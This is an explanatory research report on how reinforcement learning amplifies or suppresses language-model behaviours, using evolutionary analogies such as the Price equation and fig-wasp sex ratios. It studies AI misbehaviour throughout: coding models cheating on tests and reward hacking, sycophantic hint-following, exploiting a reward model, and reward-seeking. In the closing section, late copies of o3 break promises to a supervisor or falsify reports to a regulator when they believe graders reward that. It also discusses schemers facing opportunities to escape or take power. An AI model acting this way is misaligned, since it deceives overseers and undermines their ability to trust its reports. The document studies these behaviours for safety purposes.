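The average covers only the attempts that the model made. A solution it didn't produce contributes nothing to the average, however much reward it would have earned. A group whose attempts all get the same reward also produces no update, whether they all succeed or all fail. For example, if all sixteen attempts at a coding task pass honestly, the group doesn't push the model toward or away from cheating on that task.

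Some algorithms compare each reward with a learned prediction instead of the group's average. They can learn from a group in which every attempt failed, but only to make those attempts less likely. The freed probability goes to all the alternatives, without favoring the one that would have worked.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), RL might raise a model from solving roughly 10% of math problems to solving roughly 80%, but a model that solves none will make no progress. A run that was going well can also end up in this state. In one run described in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), accuracy on a set of math problems dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model's answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so almost every attempt failed and the model received hardly any reward that could have helped it recover.

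### A puzzle world with a known prior

It is hard to know how likely an ordinary language model was to try a given behavior before RL, or what the best choice would have been. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built a small world in which they knew both.

In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed key looks the same either way. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has, after k failures of the key, is

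π = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k).

This comes to 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one try left, the player wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) using the key and π using the hammer, so the hammer is better once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. The best player tries the key twice and then uses the hammer.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games by a scripted player that switched to the hammer with probability π. The models learned to hedge in the same way, giving the hammer a 56% probability after two failures. RL reduced this hedging, raising that probability to 77% and lowering the probability after one failure, when switching is still a mistake, from 22% to 10%. Both changes favored the choice that earns more reward, as a prediction based on optimality would imply.

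The researchers then made early switching rare in the training text, though it was still the better choice in all of these runs. Most games now came from a player who kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late for switching to matter. When the switch still made up one of every 23 decisions after two failures in the text, the model learned it in nine of ten RL runs with small groups. When it made up one of every 232 decisions or fewer, the model learned it in none of 90 runs. RL cut the small probability that the models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

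The world had nine such obstacles for testing, each with its own usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools at none of them, 53 learned to switch at all nine, and 19 ended in between. The successful runs had evidently learned a general rule, to try the other tool when the usual one fails. In one of these runs, the model never tried the alternative at one obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. So a forecaster who measures reach only for one specific action can miss a related skill that, once learned, would make that action more likely too.

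### Counting successful groups

Whether a run learned to switch looked like luck, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found a number that predicts the odds before RL starts. Call a group successful if at least one attempt in it switches at the right time and wins. If q is the model's reach on a problem and G is the number of attempts per group, then

expected successful groups = sum over all groups of [1 − (1 − q)^G].

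According to a curve fitted to 400 runs, a run had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 expected successful groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and a 90% chance with about 80.

Counting attempts works less well. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 4 or 16, nine of ten runs learned the switch, but only one of ten did with the same number in groups of 256. In groups of 256, those attempts cover only 400 problems. If 5% of those have a changed lock, the hammer can win in only about 20 groups, no matter how often the model tries it. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs learned the switch.

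They also went back to the switch that appeared in one of 232 decisions, which no run had learned. They gave 20 new runs four or eight times the original budget, and 15 learned it, close to the predicted 15.1. The behavior was therefore learnable, and premise 4 had failed because the original runs were too short. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve implies that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have a 50% chance of learning it. When the researchers split one budget into eight fresh starts, only three of ten models learned the switch in any of them, compared with nine of ten when the run continued without interruption.

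The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training setup. The models had at most 85 million parameters, they played one synthetic game in a language of 108 words and symbols, and the researchers tested one family of RL algorithms. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimizer raised the threshold two- or threefold. Dividing relative scores by their standard deviation, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, raised it by about half. Across 910 runs with thirteen recipes, the number of successful groups was always a better predictor than the number of attempts or problems, but the fitted curve could not predict the threshold for recipes outside the range tested. The method of counting is therefore better supported than any particular threshold. The researchers also looked at OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary seven-billion-parameter language model, but it made too many invalid moves for RL on the game to be practical.

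### The count for test-cheating

The coding model from the first section has a reach of 0.00009 for test-cheating. In groups of eight, the chance of at least one successful cheat is

1 − (1 − 0.00009)^8 ≈ 0.00072.

If training includes 10,000 groups on impossible tasks, about seven of them will contain a successful cheat. It would take about 49,000 groups to get 35 that do.

If the curve from the puzzle world applied here, which is only an illustration, seven successful groups would give the model about a 6% chance of learning to cheat. A real coding model might need many more successes than the puzzle models did, or far fewer. If the model had initially tried the cheat ten times as often, or once in 1,000 attempts, the same run would contain about 72 successful groups, and the chance on the same curve would be 87%. The reward for cheating is the same in both cases, but developers could tell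 them apart by sampling 100,000 attempts before RL and counting the cheats.

With the original reach and groups of 16, a run as long as the main one in *DeepSeek-R1* would have an expected count of 35 if about 7% of the questions were impossible.

### Sharpening or discovery

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RL teaches language models anything new or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do. They call the second view sharpening. Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case for it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual problems using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

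The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems that it had occasionally answered correctly and found at least one correct argument for 24 of them.

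RL can raise a model's average pass rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose the original model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, it always solves A and never solves B. Its average pass rate has risen from 26% to 50%, but the share of problems it can solve at least once in 256 attempts has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. In practice, Yue and colleagues found that RL increased both the number of problems the model nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

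If RL only sharpens what a model already does, the trained model will at best have the highest-scoring behavior among those it already produced at some noticeable rate. A model can also lose a good behavior before it has succeeded often enough to be reinforced. Distillation avoids the problem because a stronger model supplies the successful examples. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model solved more problems than its original at every number of attempts. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, a small share of the worked solutions were cheats, which gave the model examples of cheating to learn from.

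These results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and the RL methods of early 2025. Training with 32 attempts per question instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the results. Whether an ability counts as "already there" also depends on how many attempts are allowed. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. A behavior with a reach of one in a million would look new after RL to anyone who had checked only 1,000 attempts beforehand.

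*The Coverage Principle* (Chen et al., 2025) gives this a theoretical basis. Coverage is the probability that a pretrained model places on good responses, and the paper shows that it is necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed. Pretraining loss can be a poor guide to coverage, so two models with the same loss may differ in which behaviors RL can bring out. This makes the loss curves discussed earlier less useful for predicting those behaviors.

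The puzzle experiments suggest that both sides of the argument can be right. RL sharpened existing behavior when the expected number of successful groups was small, and discovered the new behavior when it was large. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* supports the case for discovery when training presents problems in a suitable order. The order could matter because easier problems can teach the steps that a harder one requires. If a solution takes four steps, and the model gets each right 5% of the time, its reach is one in 160,000. If easier problems first teach it to get each step right half the time, its reach on the full problem becomes one in 16. A forecast based on the model's reach before training would then be much too low.

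### Falling entropy

Reach can also shrink as RL goes on. Researchers often monitor this through entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p × ln p.

H is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and 0 if the model is certain of one token. e^H is then an effective number of options, two in the first case and one in the second.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui and colleagues ran RL on eleven open models. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. The relation between performance R and entropy was close to

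R = b − a × e^H,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. With a = 10 and b = 60, for example, a model with two effective options per token scores 40, and one with a single option scores 50. At that point it has no entropy left to lose, so the formula gives 50 as its limit, even if a much better behavior exists. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) adds that low entropy limits the size of later updates. This makes sense, since a model that keeps making nearly the same attempt will keep getting the same reward.

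That would explain why reward curves flatten, but it is unclear how much of the flattening is due to low entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites studies in which deliberately reducing entropy improved performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one method drove entropy almost to zero early on and still reached 71% on a mathematics benchmark, and methods that kept more entropy did not consistently do better. Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of an RL-trained model's outputs until its entropy matched the original model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the original when given many attempts.

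Entropy is an average over every token, so high entropy doesn't guarantee that a model will try a particular behavior. A coding model could keep varying its variable names and never try tampering with a test. Still, developers can influence how much a model explores. Many RL methods clip each update, limiting how far it can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adjusting these limits kept entropy from collapsing and improved pass@k throughout training. The same adjustment could presumably help a model find a cheat.

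### Mutation supply

Natural selection also has to wait for something to select. If N individuals each carry two copies of a gene, and a particular mutation arises with probability μ per copy, about 2Nμ new copies of it appear in each generation. Each spreads through the population with a probability of about 2s, where s is its selective advantage. The average wait for one that will spread is therefore

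1 / (4Nμs) generations.

If a mutation gives a 1% advantage and has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, it appears about once in 50,000 generations in a population of 10,000. It usually disappears, so the wait for a copy that survives is about 2.5 million generations. In a population of ten million, the wait is about 2,500 generations. Biologists call the rate at which new variants appear the mutation supply. Doubling the advantage halves the wait only because each copy is then more likely to survive.

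A mutation with a 1% advantage has to arise about 34 separate times to have an even chance of spreading at least once. That this is close to the 35 successful groups in the puzzle world is a coincidence. A mutation that dies out leaves nothing for the next one to build on. In RL, each successful group changes the same parameters, so progress accumulates, which is why restarting the puzzle models set training back so much.

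Biologists who rely on the phenotypic gambit assume that mutation supply does not limit adaptation. Greeff, Mnguni and Warren (2025), in *Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes*, call this assumption "unrealistically extreme" but useful, because a model's failures may reveal the constraints. They study fig wasps, which provide one of the best tests of whether animals behave optimally in situations they seldom meet.

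### Hamilton's sex ratios and Herre's fig wasps

A female fig wasp crawls into a fig, lays her eggs and usually dies there. Her sons mate inside the fig and typically never leave it, while her daughters fly off to find figs of their own. If she is the only mother in the fig, her sons compete only with one another for mates, so she should produce just enough sons to fertilize her daughters. If she shares the fig, her sons can also mate with other mothers' daughters, which makes sons more valuable.

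W. D. Hamilton worked out the best proportion of sons in 1967. Suppose n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs, and one of them produces a fraction r of sons. Counting one point for each daughter and one for each mate that a son wins, her success is proportional to

(1 − r) + r × (all daughters in the fig / all sons in the fig).

The proportion that no mother can improve on, when all the others use it too, is

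(n − 1) / 2n.

The share of sons is 25% for two mothers, 37.5% for four, and approaches 50% for a very large number. Inbreeding lowers these values in wasps, because it makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons. *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition* (Shuker, Pen and colleagues, 2005) gives the corrected formula as (n − 1)(2 − p) / [n(4 − p)], where n is the number of mothers and p is the average level of inbreeding. If p is 0.5, two mothers should each produce about 21% sons.

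Allen Herre tested the theory on wasps that differ in how often they share figs. *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios* (1987) covers 13 species, whose broods from one or two mothers agreed with the predictions at least in direction. According to Pentz's summary of Herre's work in *Adaptive and maladaptive sex ratios in a pollinating fig wasp* (2020), wasps came closest to the optimum with the numbers of mothers that their species encountered most often and were furthest from it with numbers they seldom encountered. Species that regularly encountered both one-mother and two-mother figs changed their sex ratio most between the two.

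This is what one would expect if selection perfects a response only where it is used. Small errors also reduce fitness very little. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (2022) that when two mothers each lay 210 eggs, the best number of sons is 45, but anything from 42 to 48 reduces a mother's fitness by at most about 0.1%. If only one fig in 100 had two mothers, the average loss would be at most 0.001%. They estimate that a lone mother who produces 10% sons instead of 50% gains 80% in fitness when the rest of the population produces equal numbers of sons and daughters. Selection for having mostly daughters is therefore far stronger than selection for having exactly the right number of sons in an unusual fig.

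Greeff and Kjellberg doubt that the wasps calculate much. Mothers in many species lay most of their sons first. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015, *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*) killed mothers after an hour of laying, and 66–70% of the offspring were male, compared with 14–21% when mothers lived out their lives. If a shared fig runs out of room, the eggs a mother doesn't get to lay are mostly daughters, so her proportion of sons rises automatically.

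Suppose every mother lays 20 sons and then daughters until the fig is full at 200 eggs, with each mother laying an equal share. The table compares this rule with Hamilton's simple formula and with typical observed values from *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*.

| Mothers in the fig | Hamilton's formula | Typical observed value | Rule of 20 sons first |
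|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just enough sons | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 40% | 40% |

A rule that ignores the other mothers predicts these figures about as well as the optimum does. The typical values also make the theory look more accurate than it is. In data on 25 species, Greeff and Kjellberg found that mothers sharing a fig usually produced more daughters than is optimal. In about half of the species studied, mothers do lay extra sons when other mothers are present, so the simple rule isn't the whole explanation either.

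Animals can also respond badly to situations they meet often. The wasp *Ceratosolen arabicus* shares about 15% of its figs with a related species, *C. galili*. The two don't interbreed, so a lone *C. arabicus* mother should ignore a *C. galili* female in the same fig. In an experiment by Greeff and colleagues, such mothers instead raised their proportion of sons from 10% to 25%, which lowered their fitness by about 12%. The experiment was small, with 20 broods, but the effect was large. Pentz found the same mistake in *C. galili*.

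Averaged over all figs, avoiding the mistake would give an advantage of nearly 2%. A variant with that advantage, starting at one in 10,000, would spread to half the population in about 500 generations, and the two species have shared these figs for at least 750 generations. Weak selection is therefore a poor explanation for the mistake. Greeff and colleagues suspect that the females can't tell the two species apart while laying, perhaps because much of their antennae breaks off as they squeeze into the fig. If so, avoiding the mistake would be a clear advantage, but no mutation has made it possible.

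### Situations that training rarely includes

RL can perfect a model's response to a situation only if the situation comes up in training and the model tries the best response when it does. Suppose one question in 1,000 presents some unusual situation. In a run as long as the one in *DeepSeek-R1*, the situation would come up about 333 times, with 16 attempts each time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of giving the best response, about 49 of these groups of attempts will contain a success. If the chance is 0.1%, about five will.

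In such cases the model will do whatever its more general habits lead to, like a wasp that lays her sons first in every fig. Those habits may work well, as they did for the puzzle models, which correctly applied their rule to an obstacle on which they had never practiced it. They may also misfire, as when a wasp treats a female of another species as a rival of her own species. To predict which will happen, it helps to know which common situations resemble the rare one and what training rewarded in them. Knowing the best response to the rare situation doesn't help much.

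This affects predictions about what a model would do with a real opportunity to escape or take power. Training may contain no such opportunity, in which case it cannot have selected the response that would best serve the model's goals. A schemer might still work out a good response by reasoning, but that would depend on how well its general planning skills carried over. If developers put simulated opportunities into training, a model that mistook them for real ones could succeed or fail at them, and RL would then have something to reinforce.

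## Measured changes in dispositions during reinforcement learning

Most of the arguments so far infer what training will do to a trait from how well the trait scores. Researchers can also save copies of a model during RL, measure the trait in each copy, and calculate how strongly each update selected for it. In 2026 several groups did this for dispositions, meaning a model's lasting tendencies to behave or reason in certain ways. Such measurements can show which way a disposition is moving, how fast, or where it ends up, but evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

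### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes under selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for language models during reinforcement learning.

Give every attempt a score s for the trait, such as 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. An update multiplies the probability of each attempt by some factor ω, so ω = 1.2 means that the attempt became 20% more likely. The new average of the trait is therefore the old average of ω × s. Probabilities add up to one both before and after the update, so the average of ω is 1, and

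change in trait = average(ωs) − average(s) = average(ωs) − average(ω) × average(s) = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive if attempts with more of the trait tended to become more likely. If the update can also change the score of a given attempt, by Δs, the equation has a second term:

change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + average(ω × Δs).

Biologists call the first term selection and the second transmission. Transmission is zero for a trait measurable from the output alone, such as length, because the length of a given answer doesn't depend on which copy of the model wrote it. Transmission may be nonzero for a trait inside the network, because an update can change the internal activity that a given text produces.

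Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and an update makes each correct answer 20% more likely and each wrong one 20% less likely. If 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones are long, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, even though the reward did not depend on length.

### Fisher's theorem

If the trait is fitness itself, the equation gives a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which R. A. Fisher published in 1930. An organism with fitness w changes its share of the next generation by a factor of w divided by the average fitness. The change in average fitness due to selection is then

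Cov(w / average w, w) = Var(w) / average w.

Selection therefore raises average fitness in proportion to the variation in fitness. In sexual species, only the variation that parents reliably pass on counts. The theorem leaves out transmission, which can undo the gain. In a two-gene example like Moran's, the parents all had a fitness of 1, so selection had no variation to act on. Transmission alone then lowered average fitness to 0.95, because mating shuffled the genes.

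Suppose an RL update multiplies the probability of each attempt by 1 + η × (reward − average reward), where η is small. The average reward then rises by η × Var(reward). If the algorithm divides (reward − average reward) by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, the average reward rises by η × σ instead.

With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. It is 0.5 when the model passes half the time and about 0.1 when it passes 99% or 1% of the time, so improvement is about five times slower at those extremes. The model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, because the group's σ is zero.

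### Traits that come along with the reward

Soubki and colleagues call what happened to the long answers trait hitchhiking, meaning that a trait the reward doesn't target becomes more or less common because it correlates with something the reward does target. They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. The animal preferences that Kim and Choi's students picked up from lists of words and numbers are similar.

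Soubki and colleagues used a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, where they could calculate everything exactly. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait spread when it was more common among high-quality actions and declined when it was less common among them, although the reward rule was the same in every version of the simulation.

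They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version, and a control version had no hints. Each version had three runs of 100 updates.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave each model 512 questions with wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when the hint suggested a different wrong one. A model that ignores hints would choose it equally often in both cases.

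One of the three models trained with hints that were right 50% of the time came to follow almost every wrong hint, as did two of the three trained at 75% accuracy and two of the three at 90%. In models trained with less accurate hints or none, hints had almost no effect by the end of training. The changes calculated from the Price equation for each update, summed over the run, came within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition, averaged over the three runs.

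These runs also contradict a prediction based on optimality. A model that follows every hint passes only as often as the hints are right, which is at most 90% here. The control models learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly in the same number of updates, so arithmetic scored higher and could be learned in the time available. Yet in five of the nine runs where hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following hints. A hint that is usually right does help a model that can't yet do the sums, so following hints is not purely a by-product of training. The habit probably spread because it raised the pass rate early, which left less to gain from learning arithmetic.

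A second experiment tracked traits inside a model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, during 20 updates of training on arithmetic word problems. The traits were 15 features in the model's twelfth layer, found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Before training, five had correlated most positively with reward, five most negatively, and five hardly at all. Training changed only layers after the twelfth, so a given text always produced the same features and transmission was zero.

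Features with a positive initial correlation generally became more active and those with a negative one less active, while the other five stayed near their starting levels overall. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of change reasonably well but its size poorly, because the features leveled off after about three to five updates while the model's accuracy kept improving. In terms of the equation, later updates still made some attempts more likely than others, but those differences were now only weakly related to these features. Extending the trend of the first three updates would have predicted far too large a change.

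Across the three runs, the estimated change in each update correlated with the observed change at 0.98, with a slope of 1.02. The Price equation is true by definition, so the match shows only that the researchers sampled enough attempts to estimate the covariance, and doesn't explain what drives it. They also needed the updated model to calculate ω. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes that have already happened. Forecasting would require a further rule for how the covariance changes during training.

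Developers can still use this accounting to find which updates made a model more sycophantic. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, though this only works for traits someone has thought to measure.

### A forecast from the start of training

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives such a rule and a large test of it. Beam is an open-weight language model with about 500 billion parameters. Before RL, its developers measured how common a behavior was and how much reward it earned, then used both measurements to predict how RL would affect the behavior.

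Each attempt pushes the model toward repeating it, in proportion to the attempt's relative score. A behavior that appears in a share π of attempts therefore receives a total push of π times its average relative score. Let g be its selective advantage: how much more reward it earns than the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. Relative scores average zero, so the behavior's average is (1 − π)g and that of the alternatives is −πg. The log-odds of the behavior, ln(π/(1 − π)), rise by the difference between the two pushes, which gives

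change in log-odds per batch ≈ c × [π(1 − π)g + (1 − π)πg] = 2c × g × π(1 − π).

The constant c describes the training recipe, and Reflection fitted it on a single completed run. A behavior should become more common if its g is positive, become less common if its g is negative, and stay about as common if its g is near zero.

Reflection calls this a replicator-type equation, after a family of equations in evolutionary biology. In the textbook version, each trait has its own reproduction rate, so its log-odds rise by a fixed amount each generation, however rare the trait is. Suppose a behavior starts in one attempt in 10,000, which is a log-odds of −9.21, and its log-odds rise by 0.05 per batch. The behavior needs 9.21/0.05, or about 184 batches, to appear in half of all attempts. After 100 batches the log-odds are −4.21, and the behavior still appears in only about 1.5% of attempts. A developer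 who stopped there might conclude that the behavior would stay rare, even though it was already almost 150 times as common as at the start.

Reflection's equation has the additional factor π(1 − π), because a rare behavior appears in few attempts and so is rarely reinforced. The table compares the two rules. Reflection's is scaled so that the log-odds also rise by 0.05 per batch when the behavior makes up half of the attempts.

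| Starting share | Batches to reach 50%, textbook rule | Batches to reach 50%, Reflection's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 92 | 540 |
| 0.01% | 184 | 50,000 |

The rules' predictions are nearly the same for common behaviors but differ enormously for rare ones. Both rules also assume that training pushes on behaviors smoothly, which is wrong for a behavior that is hardly ever sampled. Reflection estimated π and g from a few dozen groups of attempts, so its test provides little evidence about behaviors that start with a probability of one in 10,000.

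The same reasoning implies that the average reward rises in proportion to its standard deviation within groups, as in the version of Fisher's theorem for normalized scores. Reflection used this to predict how much each component of the reward would improve in 318 post-training runs. The predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the ceiling set by the model's pass@k before RL. Squaring these correlations shows that the equation explained about 62% of the variation in gains, compared with 21% for the ceiling.

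This is the best evidence so far that measurements taken before RL can predict how fast a model will improve. But it concerns gains in reward, and the correlation shows only that runs with larger predicted gains tended to have larger actual gains. That could be true even if every prediction were double the actual gain. For behaviors, Reflection reports that the equation correctly predicted whether RL would amplify or suppress a misbehavior under different reward functions. The developers used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed overuse of templates and unnecessary formatting.

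Because RL neglects rare behaviors, developers can also change how often a behavior occurs before RL starts. Reflection wanted Beam to decline factual questions that it couldn't answer, but the model rarely declined anything. The developers first fine-tuned it on examples, two thirds of which were refusals to guess. They then ran RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing had a higher expected reward than declining only if the model was right more than half the time. Before RL, when the model reasoned at length, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the test questions that it declined when it reasoned briefly. After RL, it gave wrong answers to 12% of them.

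The final level of a behavior is harder to predict, because its advantage can change during the run. In Reflection's first attempt to train Beam for good conversation, Beam's score in separate tests rose early and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the reward model that graded it. At the start of a run, g cannot be measured for an exploit the model has not yet found. Behaviors also spread from one kind of task to another. After training on tasks that required it to ask a simulated user follow-up questions, Beam began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, until the developers added a penalty. A forecast based only on how ordinary conversations were rewarded could easily have missed this.

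### Whether thinking about reward beats skill at the task

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, presents a toy model of how reward-seeking could emerge, in which leakage between tasks is central. It divides an AI's attempts into those in which the AI reasons about how to get reward and those in which it just does the task. Each kind has its own pass rate, and both rates can eventually reach 100%, so which kind prevails depends on what happens during training rather than on the optimum.

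Three quantities matter, the first of which is the skill gap, or how much more often reward-seeking attempts pass than other attempts. The second is the learnability of each approach, or how quickly its pass rate improves with practice. The third is transfer, or how much of what the model learns in one environment (a type of task) carries over to others.

In a single environment, reward-seeking attempts become more common as long as they pass more often than direct attempts, but the gap in pass rates closes as the direct approach improves. Suppose reward-seeking starts at 1% of attempts and the gap raises its log-odds by 0.05 in the first batch. If the gap then shrinks by 2% per batch, the log-odds rise by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, in total, and reward-seeking levels off at about 11% of attempts. If the gap shrinks by only 0.5% per batch, the total rise is 10, and reward-seeking makes up almost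 all attempts. The model ends with a perfect score in both cases. Reward-seeking can also take over without any initial gap if it improves faster with practice.

When training uses many environments, transfer between them can determine which disposition prevails. A habit of working out what the grader will reward might be useful in every environment, while a trick for sorting lists helps only with sorting lists. If transfer doubled the speed at which reward-seeking spread in the first example and the gap closed as before, reward-seeking would end at about 60% instead of 11%. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could prevail from a lower starting probability if there were more environments. Each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplied the number of environments required by roughly the same factor.

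The conclusion assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as direct skills do. The second assumption is doubtful. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with seeking reward, probably transfers very well too. The commenter also argued that if reward-seeking works only by using skills the model already has, improving those skills might be a better use of the network's capacity. The toy model leaves out that possibility because practice at one approach never improves the other, an assumption the essay calls unrealistic.

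Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used RL to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behavior, including in domains outside the training, which is evidence that dispositions transfer. Transfer can spread dispositions that developers want as well as ones they don't, and having more environments doesn't by itself make either more likely.

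### How much the starting point matters

In the *Physics of RL* model, reward-seeking can win out from a low starting probability under the right conditions. The research group Geodesic built a simpler model to study starting probabilities. In it, a policy chooses among three actions, and the push that training gives each action equals the action's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward.

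Suppose two actions earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 30% and 20%, while a third earns nothing. The average reward is 0.5, so both good actions have an advantage of 0.5, but the first gets a push of 0.15 and the second only 0.10. The first pulls further ahead, which makes its next push larger still. Geodesic proved that the ratio between two equally good actions keeps growing in favor of the one that started out more common, as long as the worse action has some probability left. Under natural selection in a large population, by contrast, two equally fit types keep the ratio they started with.

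If the two good actions start out equally common, chance determines which one the policy comes to favor. Geodesic simulated runs in which the policy learned from small samples of its own attempts, and runs with identical starting points ended with very different policies. The differences were larger with small batches and large steps.

Geodesic also considered an honest solution that works 80% of the time and a hack that always works. If the model tries the honest solution in 30% of attempts, hacks in 1% and fails in the rest, the average reward is 0.25. The push toward the honest solution is then 0.165, compared with 0.0075 for the hack, so the model mostly learns to be honest at first, even though hacking scores higher. Once nearly all of its attempts are honest, the hack is the only way left to improve, and it slowly spreads. With exact updates and unlimited time, this model of training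 always ends at the highest reward. By Reflection's rule, which agrees with Geodesic's when there are only two options, lowering the hack's starting share from 1% to 0.01% makes it take about 90 times as long to spread. In a run of fixed length, the starting share could therefore determine whether the hack takes over at all.

The result for equal rewards applies to motives. Geodesic modeled an aligned and a misaligned motive that produce the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. Whichever motive was more common at the start came to dominate, and the model's performance in training did not show which one had. This supports Mallen's view that the prior matters, and adds that RL can amplify a small initial difference. Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

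In one experiment on a real language model, identical starting points did lead to very different results. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) ran RL 60 times on the small model Qwen3.5-2B, using the same prompts in the same order and letting the model rate its own answers from 0 to 9. One run produced a model that loved the universe, another a Party loyalist, and another a model that got high ratings by declaring its draft complete and well structured. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project. The experiment also exaggerates the role of luck compared with ordinary RL, because the model sets its own reward, so what gets rewarded changes as the model changes.

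### Siding with the grader

None of this shows whether real RL produces reward-seekers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using copies of the reasoning model o3 that OpenAI had saved during an RL run aimed at capabilities, without safety training.

The researchers count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure this, they changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. Reading the model's reasoning would be less reliable, because a model can act on such a belief without mentioning it. So would telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants, because it may not believe the prompt.

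In one test, the documents concerned two ways of writing a loop in the Python programming language, a list comprehension and a for-loop. One copy of the model read that graders reward comprehensions while another authority, such as the user, prefers for-loops. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy.

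If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in favor of the grader. A model that acted only on the user's preferences would have a negative gap. The opposing authority is necessary because a model that read only about the grader might write comprehensions for other reasons. It might infer that users like them too, or reading so much about them might make it more likely to use them.

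The grader gap trended upward from early to late copies of o3, for conflicts with both users and developers. The gap stayed comparatively flat and close to zero when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the developers and an invented European regulation. So a general increase in responsiveness to the documents does not by itself explain the upward trend.

The researchers ran the same test for honesty. In one set of tasks, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The documents said either that graders reward finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the opposite. The early copy behaved similarly under both beliefs, but the late copy's honesty depended heavily on what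 it believed the grader rewarded. A good score on an honesty test might therefore show only that the model believes the test rewards honesty.

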